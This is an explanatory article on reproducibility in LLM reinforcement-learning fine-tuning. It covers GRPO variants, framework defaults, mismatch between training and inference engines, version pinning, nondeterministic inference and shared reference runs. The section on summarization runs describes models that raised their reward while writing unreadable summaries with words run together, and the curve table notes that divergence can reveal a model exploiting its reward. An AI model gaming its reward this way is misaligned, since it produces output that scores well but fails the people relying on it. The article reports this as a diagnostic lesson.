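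Per-token averaging removes most, but not all, of the bias. If the long response had 190 tokens instead of 100, the weight of every token, including those in the short response, would fall from 1/110 to 1/200. Tokens in batches with long responses therefore count for less. With a fixed constant, the weight stays at 0.0025. *λ-GRPO* (2025) treats all of these rules as guesses and proposes learning the weighting during training.

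Liu and colleagues named their corrected method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It uses the fixed constant and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. They compared it with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the same mathematics problems and prompt format. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers became much shorter, and its accuracy did not suffer. This supports the claim that Dr. GRPO needs fewer tokens for similar accuracy.

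The paper is better known for its 7-billion-parameter model, Oat-Zero, which scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, against 26.7% for SimpleRL-Zero and 16.7% for PRIME-Zero. In *Rollout Cards*, a proposal for publishing the records behind reported scores, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) misread this result by attributing gains over these two models to the loss correction alone, with no change to the data, model or algorithm. They put the gains at 7.3 and 15.7 points, but the scores in the original table differ by 16.6 and 26.6, and the rival models came from different recipes. Oat-Zero's 43.3% is only 13 correct answers out of 30, and its score fell to 28.0% when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated it.

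Some results from biased code still hold after the bias is corrected. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones, a comparison that length bias could easily distort. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers repeated the comparison with the corrected loss.

### One name for several algorithms

Liu and colleagues also checked the PPO code in five public repositories, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, as it stood in March 2025. All five divided the loss by the length of the response, although the PPO objective contains no such division. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. Carrino and colleagues have since included the division in their formula for PPO's objective, whereas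 Liu and colleagues leave it out.

The name GRPO now covers a wider range of methods. The table compares three published versions with the defaults of TRL's GRPO trainer, as Hugging Face documented them for the development version after release 1.6.0.

| Version | Loss averaging | Drift penalty | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO as first published (2024) | Per response | Yes | Same limit up and down |
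| DAPO (2025) | Per token | No | Higher limit for increases |
| Dr. GRPO (March 2025) | Fixed constant | No | Same limit up and down |
| TRL's GRPO defaults (after v1.6.0) | Per token | No | No effect with one update per batch |

Someone who trains with TRL's defaults and reports "GRPO" has used DAPO's averaging, no drift penalty and a clip that never takes effect. These defaults keep little of the original method besides the comparison of responses within a group. A single TRL setting switches the averaging to the original version, Dr. GRPO's or one of several others.

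In verl, the loss can be averaged per token, or summed over the tokens in each response and then averaged over responses. In the example with responses of 10 and 100 tokens, the second rule gives each token a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.0091, which is 55 times as much. Adam would mostly cancel this factor if it were constant, but it equals the average response length, which changes during training, so the two rules will not produce the same run.

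Masters and colleagues examined one commit (an exact saved state of the code) from each of three libraries: verl (6eeb571), TRL (88826fd) and OpenRLHF (64c1cc4). They report that the libraries' defaults differ in how the loss is averaged, whether the upper and lower clipping limits are separate, and whether groups with identical rewards are discarded. They don't list the default values beside this claim, so it is better evidence that the defaults differ than of how much they differ. The DAPO recipe changed all three when it reached 50% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that score alone doesn't show which changes mattered.

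If one group runs GRPO in TRL and another runs it in OpenRLHF, adding seeds makes the estimate of the gap between their average scores more precise, but the gap still includes the effect of every difference in defaults. Comparing a new method built in one framework with a baseline from another has the same problem.

### Two engines, two probabilities for one token

Two programs can use the same formulas but feed them different probabilities. The inference engine that generates the rollouts, such as vLLM, rounds differently from the training engine that computes the gradients, such as PyTorch's FSDP, even when both hold the same weights.

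BF16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds more coarsely than FP16, another 16-bit format. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues that attributes much of the disagreement between the training and inference engines to BF16, because its rounding errors accumulate as the response gets longer. They found that using FP16 in both engines substantially reduces the disagreement. In mixture-of-experts models, the two engines may also send the same token to different experts. One remedy is to record the inference engine's choices and reuse them in training.

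GRPO's update rule assumes on-policy training, where the rollouts come from the model being updated. When one engine generates the rollouts and another computes the update, the rollouts come from a slightly different model, so the training is off-policy. Tokens that the inference engine picks too often then have too much influence on the update.

Suppose the inference engine picks token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4, while the training engine gives each 0.5. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each token's update by a weight p/q, where p is the training engine's probability and q is the inference engine's. The weight is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 for A and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for B. On average, A then counts for 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5 and B for 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, matching the training engine's probabilities.

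Rare tokens make this correction unstable. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.001, the weight is 10, and one appearance of the token can dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues introduced for this problem in 2025, caps the weight, for example at 2. The cap reduces noise but leaves some bias, because the rare token now counts for 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 on average instead of 0.01.

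PPO's clipping looks similar but usually doesn't address the mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the full ratio as a product:

p_now / q = (p_now / p_old) × (p_old / q)

Here p_old is the training engine's probability at the time of the rollout, and p_now is its probability after some updates. PPO clips the first factor, which doesn't contain q, so the clipping can't detect a disagreement between the engines. Truncated importance sampling acts on the second factor. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also concludes that ordinary clipping can't solve the problem.

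Token-level correction is also limited because it doesn't correct for differences in the probability of the text before each token. If the training engine assigns each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the inference engine does, the whole response is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the training engine, even though no token's weight exceeds 1.001.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured the effect of the correction in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle, with three runs of each configuration. In one set of runs, the inference engine stored the weights in an 8-bit format, which increases the mismatch. In another, the inference engine was stale, meaning that it kept the starting weights while the training engine updated its own. Many frameworks allow some staleness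 so that neither engine has to wait for the other. When the inference engine used current 16-bit weights, training raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit engine (%) | Accuracy with stale engine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |

With the 8-bit engine, truncated importance sampling recovered 16.8 of the 20.1 points lost, and clipping recovered nothing. The test had only 64 puzzles, so the remaining 3.3 points may be noise, but the 16.8-point gap between the two methods is unlikely to be. The stale engine did far more damage, and even the best correction in the study reached only 32.0%. According to Li and colleagues, this is because the rounding difference stays about the same size throughout training, while the gap from stale weights grows with each update and biases the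 next one.

These experiments enlarged the mismatch on purpose. The 46.5% reference run also had two engines, with the usual small mismatch between them, so the study doesn't measure how much damage that smaller mismatch does. Hugging Face considers it serious enough that TRL applies truncated importance sampling by default whenever vLLM generates the rollouts. One setting turns this correction off, and another replaces it with a masked version, which discards tokens or responses with extreme ratios instead of limiting their weight. A paper would use the same algorithm name for runs that differ in these settings.

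### Failures that don't stop the run

A mistake in ordinary software often causes a crash, but RL code can keep updating the model on faulty data, and the reward may even rise. Masters and colleagues audited 50 training and evaluation repositories and found none that report the number of failed rollouts next to the headline score.

Frameworks also treat failures differently. If a reward function crashes, the Verifiers library records a reward of 0. If a reward function runs but returns no value for a rollout, TRL marks that reward as missing and skips it when adding up the rewards from several functions. One of verl's reward components returns 0 when grading takes too long.

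A false zero changes the advantage of every response in its group. Suppose all four rollouts for a prompt are correct, but the grader times out on the last and scores it 0. The true rewards are equal, so the model should learn nothing from this group. But with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO computes advantages of 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. The model learns to avoid a correct answer, and if graders time out more often on long responses, it also learns to write shorter ones.

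Masters and colleagues collected further cases from the frameworks' public bug reports. In verl, rollouts came back as empty strings while training continued (issue 1170). In ms-swift, another framework, a Gemma 4 model generated garbage while training continued (issue 9096). A log of response lengths would show the empty strings, but someone would have to read the rollouts to recognize garbage of normal length.

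A third report concerns GRPO training of Qwen3-4B in verl (issue 2165). When the training code converted conversations back into tokens, it inserted an empty pair of thinking markers into the model's turns. These markers, which were absent from the inference engine's text, shifted the boundaries of the turns by tens of tokens in conversations of about 40,000 tokens, so the code could treat the wrong tokens as the model's own. Six users independently reproduced the problem, which makes it the best supported of these cases. Importance sampling can't correct it because the two engines process different text.

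In OpenRLHF, a user found that reward curves diverged between versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of vLLM, although the seed was the same (issue 1108). The version change may have caused this, but runs with the same seed and settings can also diverge, as the two seed-42 GRPO runs in the Cue-GRPO experiments did. Confirming the cause would require running several seeds with each version. A test that takes less compute is to give both versions the same weights and text and compare their token probabilities with the training engine's.

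## What must be pinned for a run to be repeated?

Pinning means recording an exact version so that another person can get the same one. Researchers often pin the training code, but a tuning run depends on much more than that. For example, someone who wants to find out whether a new version of vLLM changed a reward curve has to know which version produced the old curve and everything else that went into the run.

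### What a commit hash covers

Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code, computes a hash for each commit from the contents of the tracked files and the commit's history. Changing even one character in a tracked file gives the next commit a different hash, so a hash reliably identifies the code in one repository. People usually shorten it to its first few characters, as in verl's 6eeb571.

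A commit hash doesn't cover edits that the researcher never committed. If someone changes a default in a file, starts the run and records the current hash, that hash identifies code that didn't produce the result. Saving the uncommitted changes and any new files with the run solves this.

The hash also leaves out the libraries that the code calls, unless the repository lists their exact versions. These versions can matter a lot. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces a bug to a September 2024 change in DeepSpeed, a library that many frameworks use to spread training over several processors. To save memory, training code often splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before each update. In runs that kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory, the bug meant that only the first micro-batch's gradients reached the optimizer. If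 each processor handles four micro-batches per update, three-quarters of the batch has no effect.

The DeepSpeed bug affected supervised training through OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory. Two people using the same OpenRLHF commit but different DeepSpeed versions could get quite different models and see no error message. The bug also distorted published comparisons, because it weakened the supervised baselines but not the newer methods, which ran in verl without DeepSpeed.

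Data and model weights usually come from a website, where a name points to the latest version and the owner can replace the files. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the chat template come with the model, so an update to either can change every prompt even if the command stays the same. Reward models and judge models also have their own versions. A judge available only through a company's online service is especially hard to pin, because the company can change or withdraw it.

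A container packages the installed libraries into one file, which preserves much of the software. It doesn't include the hardware or the graphics driver, which belongs to the host machine.

### A complete run record

OpenRLHF's *Quick Start* gives some options for an RL run on mathematics problems. The table expands them into a full record. The model, prompts, reward file, batch size, number of engines and named software versions come from the *Quick Start*, and the other entries are invented.

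| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | OpenRLHF 0.10.2, commit 4c1d9e2, no uncommitted edits |
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, revision 8b2e04d |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Same revision, template not overridden |
| Prompts | dapo-math-17k, revision a77d210 |
| Reward | math_reward_func.py from the same commit, no reward model |
| Settings | Rollout batch size 128, all others (defaults included) in a saved file |
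| Seeds | 42 for data order, rollouts and new weights |
| Libraries | vLLM 0.19.0, DeepSpeed 0.18.2, all others in a saved list |
| Container | Image 5d07e3b |
| Hardware | One machine, eight H100 processors with 80 GB each, two vLLM engines, driver 580.65 |
| Evaluation | Checkpoint at step 500, AIME 2025, evaluation code e19b6f3, 32 answers per question, temperature 0.6, 32,768-token limit, no judge model |

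The training program can write most of this itself when the run starts, which is safer than filling it in afterwards.

Even a full list of settings may not match what ran. OpenRLHF accepts two settings for Muon, an alternative to the Adam optimizer, but DeepSpeed 0.18 hard-codes both values, so the settings have no effect. Someone who sets the number of internal steps to 10 gets 5 and a warning. If a later DeepSpeed release starts using the setting, the same command will train a different model.

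### When a framework changes under its name

Earlier releases of OpenRLHF supported KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, as well as iterative DPO, knowledge distillation and reward models that score each step of a solution. The developers have removed all four, and in OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* they tell anyone who needs them to pin an older release. If a paper reports a KTO run in OpenRLHF without a version, a reader who installs the current release won't find the method.

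The commands have changed too. Release 0.10.2 moved every option under a prefix, so the learning rate, for example, is now "adam.lr". OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* says the old names were removed, and according to OpenRLHF's *Troubleshooting*, old scripts now stop with the error "unrecognized arguments". The error is inconvenient but harmless because the run never starts. A changed default is more dangerous because the old script still runs but trains a different model.

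### What pinning costs

A pinned environment gets harder to run as the hardware and software around it change. In 2023, Hugging Face set up OpenAI's 2019 preference-tuning code to compare learning curves. The code needed version 1 of TensorFlow, which wouldn't run on Nvidia's A100 processors. It also couldn't run on a single V100, an older model, because it splits a large batch across eight processors and can't process it in pieces. Eight V100s with 16 GB each ran out of memory. Only eight V100s with 32 GB each worked, and Hugging Face found just one cloud machine that had them.

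Some of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so Hugging Face substituted similar datasets, and acknowledges that this may have changed the results. After four years, having the right commit was no longer enough to repeat the original runs exactly. A container would have preserved the TensorFlow installation, but not the data or the supply of V100 GPUs.

Pinning a library version also preserves its bugs. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a one-line error in TRL's GRPO code. When correcting the drift penalty, the code replaced each token's importance ratio with the average over the whole response. This produced the wrong gradients, but the loss still fell, and no one noticed the error until a contributor compared the code with a DeepSeek specification.

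An older version is sometimes the better one to pin. Another TRL bug affected runs where the trainer and vLLM share a processor. vLLM didn't receive the updated weights after coming out of sleep mode, so the reward stayed flat, with no warning. Verma advises pinning a version from before the bug or applying the fix.

A research group can keep the old environment to check the published number and use a maintained version for new experiments. It should then rerun the baseline in the maintained version, because a score from the old environment may be affected by a bug that has since been fixed.

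### Why one seed gives different answers

Two runs can differ even with a complete record, the same machine and the same seed. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Text generation normally uses no operation that depends on which of a graphics processor's cores finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one processor gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the cores' random finishing times are therefore not the main reason the order varies during text generation, though many people assume they are.

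The order of additions changes because of batching. An inference engine processes many requests together, running a small program called a kernel for each operation. If a processor has 100 cores and there are 500 requests, each core can do all the additions for five of them. With only two requests, this approach would leave 98 cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. The rounding of one request's numbers therefore depends on how many other requests the engine is processing. In RL, the batch shrinks as short rollouts finish, and small differences in timing can change which requests run together.

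Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K at temperature 0, under three levels of server load. The model's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The effect is mostly harmless for an evaluation of this size, but it can matter more in RL, where the changed texts become training data.

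### Kernels that always add in the same order

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations that involve long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to use one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's own library.

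Attention is harder because generating a token requires a sum over all the earlier tokens, which is worth splitting when the text is long. A normal kernel picks the number of splits that will keep the cores busy, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four splits of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the split size instead. With a size of 256, it always divides the 1,000 tokens into three splits of 256 and one of 232.

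With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with normal vLLM, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 after improvements to attention. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a 61.5% loss of throughput, but throughput fell by 38%, and 61.5% is the increase in time from 26 to 42 seconds.

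The guarantee holds only for one setup, since a different processor or library version can still change the result. The number of processors also matters, because engines often split each matrix across several of them (tensor parallelism) and then add up the partial results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that changing this number can change outputs even at temperature 0, and introduces kernels that add in the same tree-shaped order for any number of processors.

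vLLM now has its own batch-invariant mode, though vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes it as beta. An older version of the page required Nvidia's H- or B-series processors, while the newer one also covers earlier Nvidia models and some from AMD and Intel. Anyone who reports using this mode should therefore give the vLLM version too.

### Repeating a whole training run

RL needs varied rollouts, so sampling has to be made repeatable without setting the temperature to 0. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, another inference engine, does this. SGLang adds random noise to the scores of the possible tokens and picks the token with the highest total. It computes the noise with a formula that takes the seed as input, so the same scores and seed always give the same token.

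The SGLang developers combined this with slime, an RL framework, and trained Qwen3-8B twice with GRPO. At first, rollouts and losses matched only for the early iterations. The two runs produced identical curves after changes on the training side, including an older version of the attention kernel and deterministic settings in PyTorch and the communication software. At that point the mode worked only for dense models (not mixtures of experts) on one or two processors. With more than two, the order in which partial results are added can change the answer.

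verl added a similar mode, which Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (updated June 2026), describe in five layers:

- PyTorch uses deterministic operations where they exist, and the code seeds every random number generator.
- verl sets the relevant environment variables before any worker process starts and passes them to all of them. One of these fixes how Python orders some of its data.
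- vLLM runs in batch-invariant mode, with a seed for each request.
- Every request gets a fixed priority and goes to the same copy of the engine each time.
- The reward model scores one response at a time, because vLLM's scoring function has no batch-invariant mode.

Some operations have no deterministic version, and for these PyTorch only prints a warning. Deterministic mode also doesn't work for rollouts in which the model uses tools over several turns, because the tools take a different amount of time in every run, which changes the order in which requests reach the engine.

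Each request's seed is the run's seed plus the index of the engine copy that handles it. If the code works as this description implies, two rollouts for the same prompt on the same copy will be identical. GRPO would then have fewer distinct rollouts to compare, so users should check that the rollouts in a group differ.

### How much slower deterministic runs are

The table converts the published figures to running time, with normal mode as 1. The figures come from different models and workloads, so small differences between rows mean little.

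| Measurement | Setup | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM with the new kernels | 1.62 |
| LMSYS | SGLang's mode, two faster attention options | 1.24–1.46, mean 1.34 |
| Hu and colleagues | verl, whole training run, no reward model | 1.11–1.43 |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's mode on a server, per token | 1.59–6.34 |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM's mode on a server, per token | 2.83–10.3 |
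| Xin and colleagues | Detent on a server, per token, averages | 1.08–1.11 |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent, whole RL step, per token | up to 1.18 |

The highest numbers are a poor guide to RL because they come from busy servers where requests wait in a queue, and in some runs the queue kept growing. In an RL test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SGLang's mode, used with a matching trainer, took 1.47 times as long per token as normal training.

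Detent is faster because it keeps the engine's quick kernels where they are already batch-invariant. It fixes only the few values that let the batch affect which kernel is chosen, and tunes them for the expected workload. In tests of three models, all 512 rollouts per model stayed bit-for-bit identical when the other requests in the batch changed. With SGLang's mode, seeded rollouts stayed the same when all requests used plain temperature sampling, but changed whenever one other request in the batch used a different sampling method. These measurements come from Detent's own developers.

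Another approach, used in *LLM-42* (2026), is to generate tokens at full speed, recompute them in a fixed order, and redo any that differ. The overhead depends on how many requests need repeatable output, and in RL every rollout does. *CoRun* (2026), which instead processes batches of a fixed shape, reports that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request needed repeatable output.

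### What an exact repeat is good for

If a run collapses at step 300, an engineer with a deterministic setup can replay it, stop just before the collapse and inspect the rollouts. In a normal setup, the collapse might not happen again.

Exact repetition also makes it possible to test a change that shouldn't affect training, such as reorganized code, with only two runs. Detecting a one-point effect from ordinary runs with an SD of one point would take 34. If the curves before and after the change are identical to the last digit, the change had no visible effect on that run. If they differ, the two runs can't show whether the change helps or hurts on average, because any small difference in rounding would also separate the curves.

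Hu and colleagues list fair comparison of algorithms as another use, but exact repetition helps much less there, because it reproduces one algorithm's lead over another without showing whether that lead holds for other seeds.

A deterministic run can also behave differently from a normal one. Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in a setup known to be unstable. With the normal engine, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the trainer and the engine computed identical probabilities, removing the mismatch between them, and the run remained stable. One run of each is weak evidence about how often collapses happen, but it is a reason to list the deterministic mode among a recipe's settings.

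### Three seeds, one run

A run can be repeatable by accident. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used the OXRL framework to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with DPO, using seeds 42, 123 and 456, and all three runs scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K.

OXRL never passed the run's seed to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the dataset and divides it among the processors. The sampler therefore used its default seed of 0 in every run. The runs started from pretrained weights and generated no rollouts, so only the data order could have differed between them. Because it didn't, all three runs made byte-identical updates.

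The mistake was in the code that called PyTorch, although Li calls it a bug in PyTorch. PyTorch's default exists because all the processors need the same shuffle to divide the data without overlap.

After fixing the problem, Li retrained five methods with the same three seeds. The standard deviations here use the number of runs minus one as the divisor, so they are slightly larger than Li's.

| Method | Before the fix (%) | Seed 42 (%) | Seed 123 (%) | Seed 456 (%) | SD (points) |
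|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 2.18 |

Before the fix, every standard deviation (SD) at this size was zero, which made any difference look certain. KTO's lead over DPO was 0.53 points with a standard error of 0. The SDs from the new runs give a standard error of 1.32 points, so a lead of that size could easily be due to chance. For DPO and SimPO, the old score was also higher than all three new ones, by at least 1.6 and 2.35 points respectively. The default data order may have happened to favor these methods.

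The defect doesn't explain everything in the study. In a separate experiment, 12 of 20 DPO variants had byte-identical final losses across five seeds. Identical training should give identical answers at temperature 0, yet the SD of accuracy is at least 0.6 points for every variant and 2.27 for plain DPO. Server load is unlikely to explain that much, since it moved accuracy by only 0.3 points in tests by Xin and colleagues. Until someone explains this spread, those five seeds are doubtful evidence of variation between training runs.

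An easy check for this defect is to have the training code log the identifiers of the first hundred examples in the order it uses them. The list should be the same for two runs with the same seed and different for two runs with different seeds. Comparing checksums of the final weights is a useful second test, and two runs with different seeds but the same checksum count as one run.

In RL, checking the list of examples is the more important test, because rollouts can vary between seeds even if the data order doesn't. The final scores will then differ, so nobody will suspect a problem, but the measured spread will leave out the effect of data order and may be too small.

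Runs with different seeds can also overlap in the seeds their engines use. With two engine copies, verl's deterministic mode uses seeds 42 and 43 for a run with seed 42, and 43 and 44 for a run with seed 43. OpenAI's 2019 code avoided this by spacing the seeds of its processes 100,003 apart. If a framework adds small numbers to the seed, choosing run seeds that are far apart also prevents the overlap.

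## What can others check against a shared reference run?

A reference run is a published training run that comes with its settings, code version and log. Most people who reimplement a method can't repeat the original run bit for bit, but they can compare their training log with the original's. The logs show when the two runs diverged and which measurement diverged first. This narrows down the cause, whereas a difference in final score shows only that something changed.

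### What each curve shows

A useful log records the following measurements throughout the run, though the held-out score usually comes only every few dozen steps.

| Curve | What it measures | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Average reward of the rollouts | Whether training raises the reward at all |
| Divergence | Distance from the starting model's token probabilities | Updates that are too large, or a model exploiting its reward |
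| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | Rollouts becoming nearly identical |
| Response length | Average number of tokens | Empty or rambling responses, or a bias toward length |
| Clipped fraction | Share of tokens outside the clipping limits | Larger or smaller steps than in the reference run |
| Gradient norm | Overall size of the gradient | Faulty batches (spikes) or no signal (near zero) |
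| Held-out score | Accuracy on questions outside the training data | A rising reward without better answers |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities (DPO) | Likelihood of each kind of response | Whether chosen responses became more likely or only fell more slowly |

Hugging Face gives an example of how the code measures divergence. Three tokens in a response have log-probabilities of −3.321, −4.998 and −3.869 before an update and −3.653, −5.041 and −3.234 after it. The changes are −0.332, −0.043 and 0.635, which add up to 0.26. The log averages this sum over many responses. The sum can be negative for a single response, but the true average can't be. If the logged average stays clearly below zero, the code is probably using different probabilities from those that generated the responses, for example because it leaves out the temperature or mishandles the padding added to short texts.

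Settings that change during training belong in the log too. OpenAI's 2019 preference-tuning code starts the penalty coefficient β at 0.15, then raises or lowers it to hold the divergence near 6. Two runs can therefore have similar divergence curves even if one needs a much stronger penalty, a difference that would show in the curve of β.

### Matching OpenAI's 2019 curves

When Hugging Face rebuilt this code in 2023, the team first got OpenAI's original program running again and logged new runs from it. The team then compared those runs with runs of its own program, using the same data, settings and starting weights (the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters). The project's repository, *lm-human-preference-details* by the GitHub user vwxyzjn, describes runs with ten seeds for each of two tasks, continuing text in a positive style and continuing it in a descriptive style. The plots overlay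 17 measurements from the two programs, including reward, divergence, β, entropy, clipped fraction and the separate losses.

Hugging Face calls the learning curves nearly identical, which is good evidence that the new program behaves like OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's published results, because OpenAI had lost part of its data and both programs ran on substitute data. Hugging Face reports no statistical test of the match. If OpenAI's code also had ten runs per task, a test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations in a final score, so smaller differences could remain.

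The repository is less clear about the code version. The text lists commit 46725b for the ten seeds, but the plotting command selects runs with a tag ending in 4f42012, which appears to refer to a different commit. The difference may be harmless, for example if a later change affected only the plots, but readers can't tell from the instructions which version to install to repeat the runs. If the program wrote its commit hash into each log, readers could identify the version used.

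Separate runs generate different rollouts, so their curves can match only approximately. To find the remaining differences, the team gave both programs the same inputs and compared the numbers. For one test token, OpenAI's program computed a raw score of −111.303955 and the new one −111.3040. To get this agreement, the team had to add padding on the left and number the token positions to skip it. The Hugging Face library also stops generating at an end-of-text token, while OpenAI's code continues to a fixed length, so the team turned off the early stop.

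The comparison of the two versions of Adam also used recorded inputs. The difference between the versions clearly affected full training runs only with GPT-2 XL, so it probably wouldn't have shown up in final scores from the smallest GPT-2. Matching scores on a small model therefore don't guarantee that two programs will behave alike on a large one.

### High reward, unreadable summaries

The 2023 project left out OpenAI's summarization tasks. One run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, on a machine priced at $31.21 an hour. The reward rose, but the team couldn't reproduce OpenAI's finding that the model learned to copy well-chosen sentences.

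Hugging Face returned to summarization in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, working from OpenAI's 2020 study of summaries of Reddit posts. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. Every model went through supervised training, reward-model training and PPO, all with the same learning rate, whereas OpenAI had searched for a rate for each stage. Hugging Face published a checkpoint and a log for each of these 36 runs.

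The team couldn't compare its new curves directly with OpenAI's because the starting models were different. It instead checked whether larger models wrote better summaries, as OpenAI had found, and they did. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summary over the human-written one almost 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, but both are more than twice as large, so the result is weak evidence about which training code is better.

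Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed despite earning a higher final reward than the other runs, even after the penalty for drift. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to run words together without spaces. There were signs of trouble in the divergence curves, which reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. If a summary uses all 53 available tokens, a divergence of 50 is 0.94 per token, which makes a typical chosen token e^0.94, or 2.6, times as likely as before PPO. A divergence of 85 makes it 5 times as likely.

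With β at 0.05, these divergences reduced the reward by only 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the reward model's scores rose enough to offset that. The reward model was unreliable at this size. Reward models with 1 billion parameters agreed with GPT-3.5 in only about 40% of summary comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the larger ones.

In the DPO runs, the rewards of both the chosen and the rejected summaries generally fell as training went on. This problem doesn't show up in the loss, which depends only on the gap between the two rewards. In DPO, a response's reward is β times the change in its log-probability since the start of training. With β at 0.05, a reward of −0.5 for a chosen summary would mean that its log-probability had fallen by 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely than at the start.

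Falling chosen rewards don't always mean a bad model. On two sample posts in the paper, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the small DPO model's summaries at 1.35 and −0.68, and the supervised model's at −3.42 and −3.99. But the DPO models were worse than ordinary reward models at predicting which summary people preferred, at every size and with every seed. Readers can check for falling chosen rewards only if the log records the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, not just the gap between them.

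Response length also explains why rescaling the rewards seemed to make the model worse at summarizing. Models trained with rewards rescaled by their standard deviation in each batch, as in OpenAI's 2019 code, wrote shorter summaries that won fewer comparisons. When the team compared summaries of similar length, models trained with and without rescaling performed about equally well.

### Runs that projects publish

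The 2019 comparison used Open RL Benchmark, a shared collection of RL training logs with a plotting program. The logs are on Weights & Biases, a commercial logging service. A single command selects runs by project, model and code tag, and pairs up measurements that the two programs log under different names. As long as the logs stay online, anyone can redraw the plots or add a new run. When comparing clipped fractions, a reader should check that both programs average over the same updates, because the new program's measurement has "avg" in its name and OpenAI's doesn't.

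Open-Instruct, the tuning framework from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), pairs tracked runs with the scripts that reproduce them. Its documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* covers Tülu 3 at 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 at 7 and 13 billion. Each model has a script that runs on four machines. The log includes separate log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, both rewards, the gap between the rewards, and how often the chosen response has the higher reward. It doesn't list the gradient norm or a held-out score.

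Ai2 describes the retrained models as "roughly on par" with the released ones and warns that seeds may change the results slightly, but gives no range. The retrained Tülu model scored lower on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, but Ai2 partly discounts that result because the grading program often misreads answers. Outsiders can compare their training curves with Ai2's, but they can't repeat its final evaluation exactly because Ai2 used unreleased internal tools.

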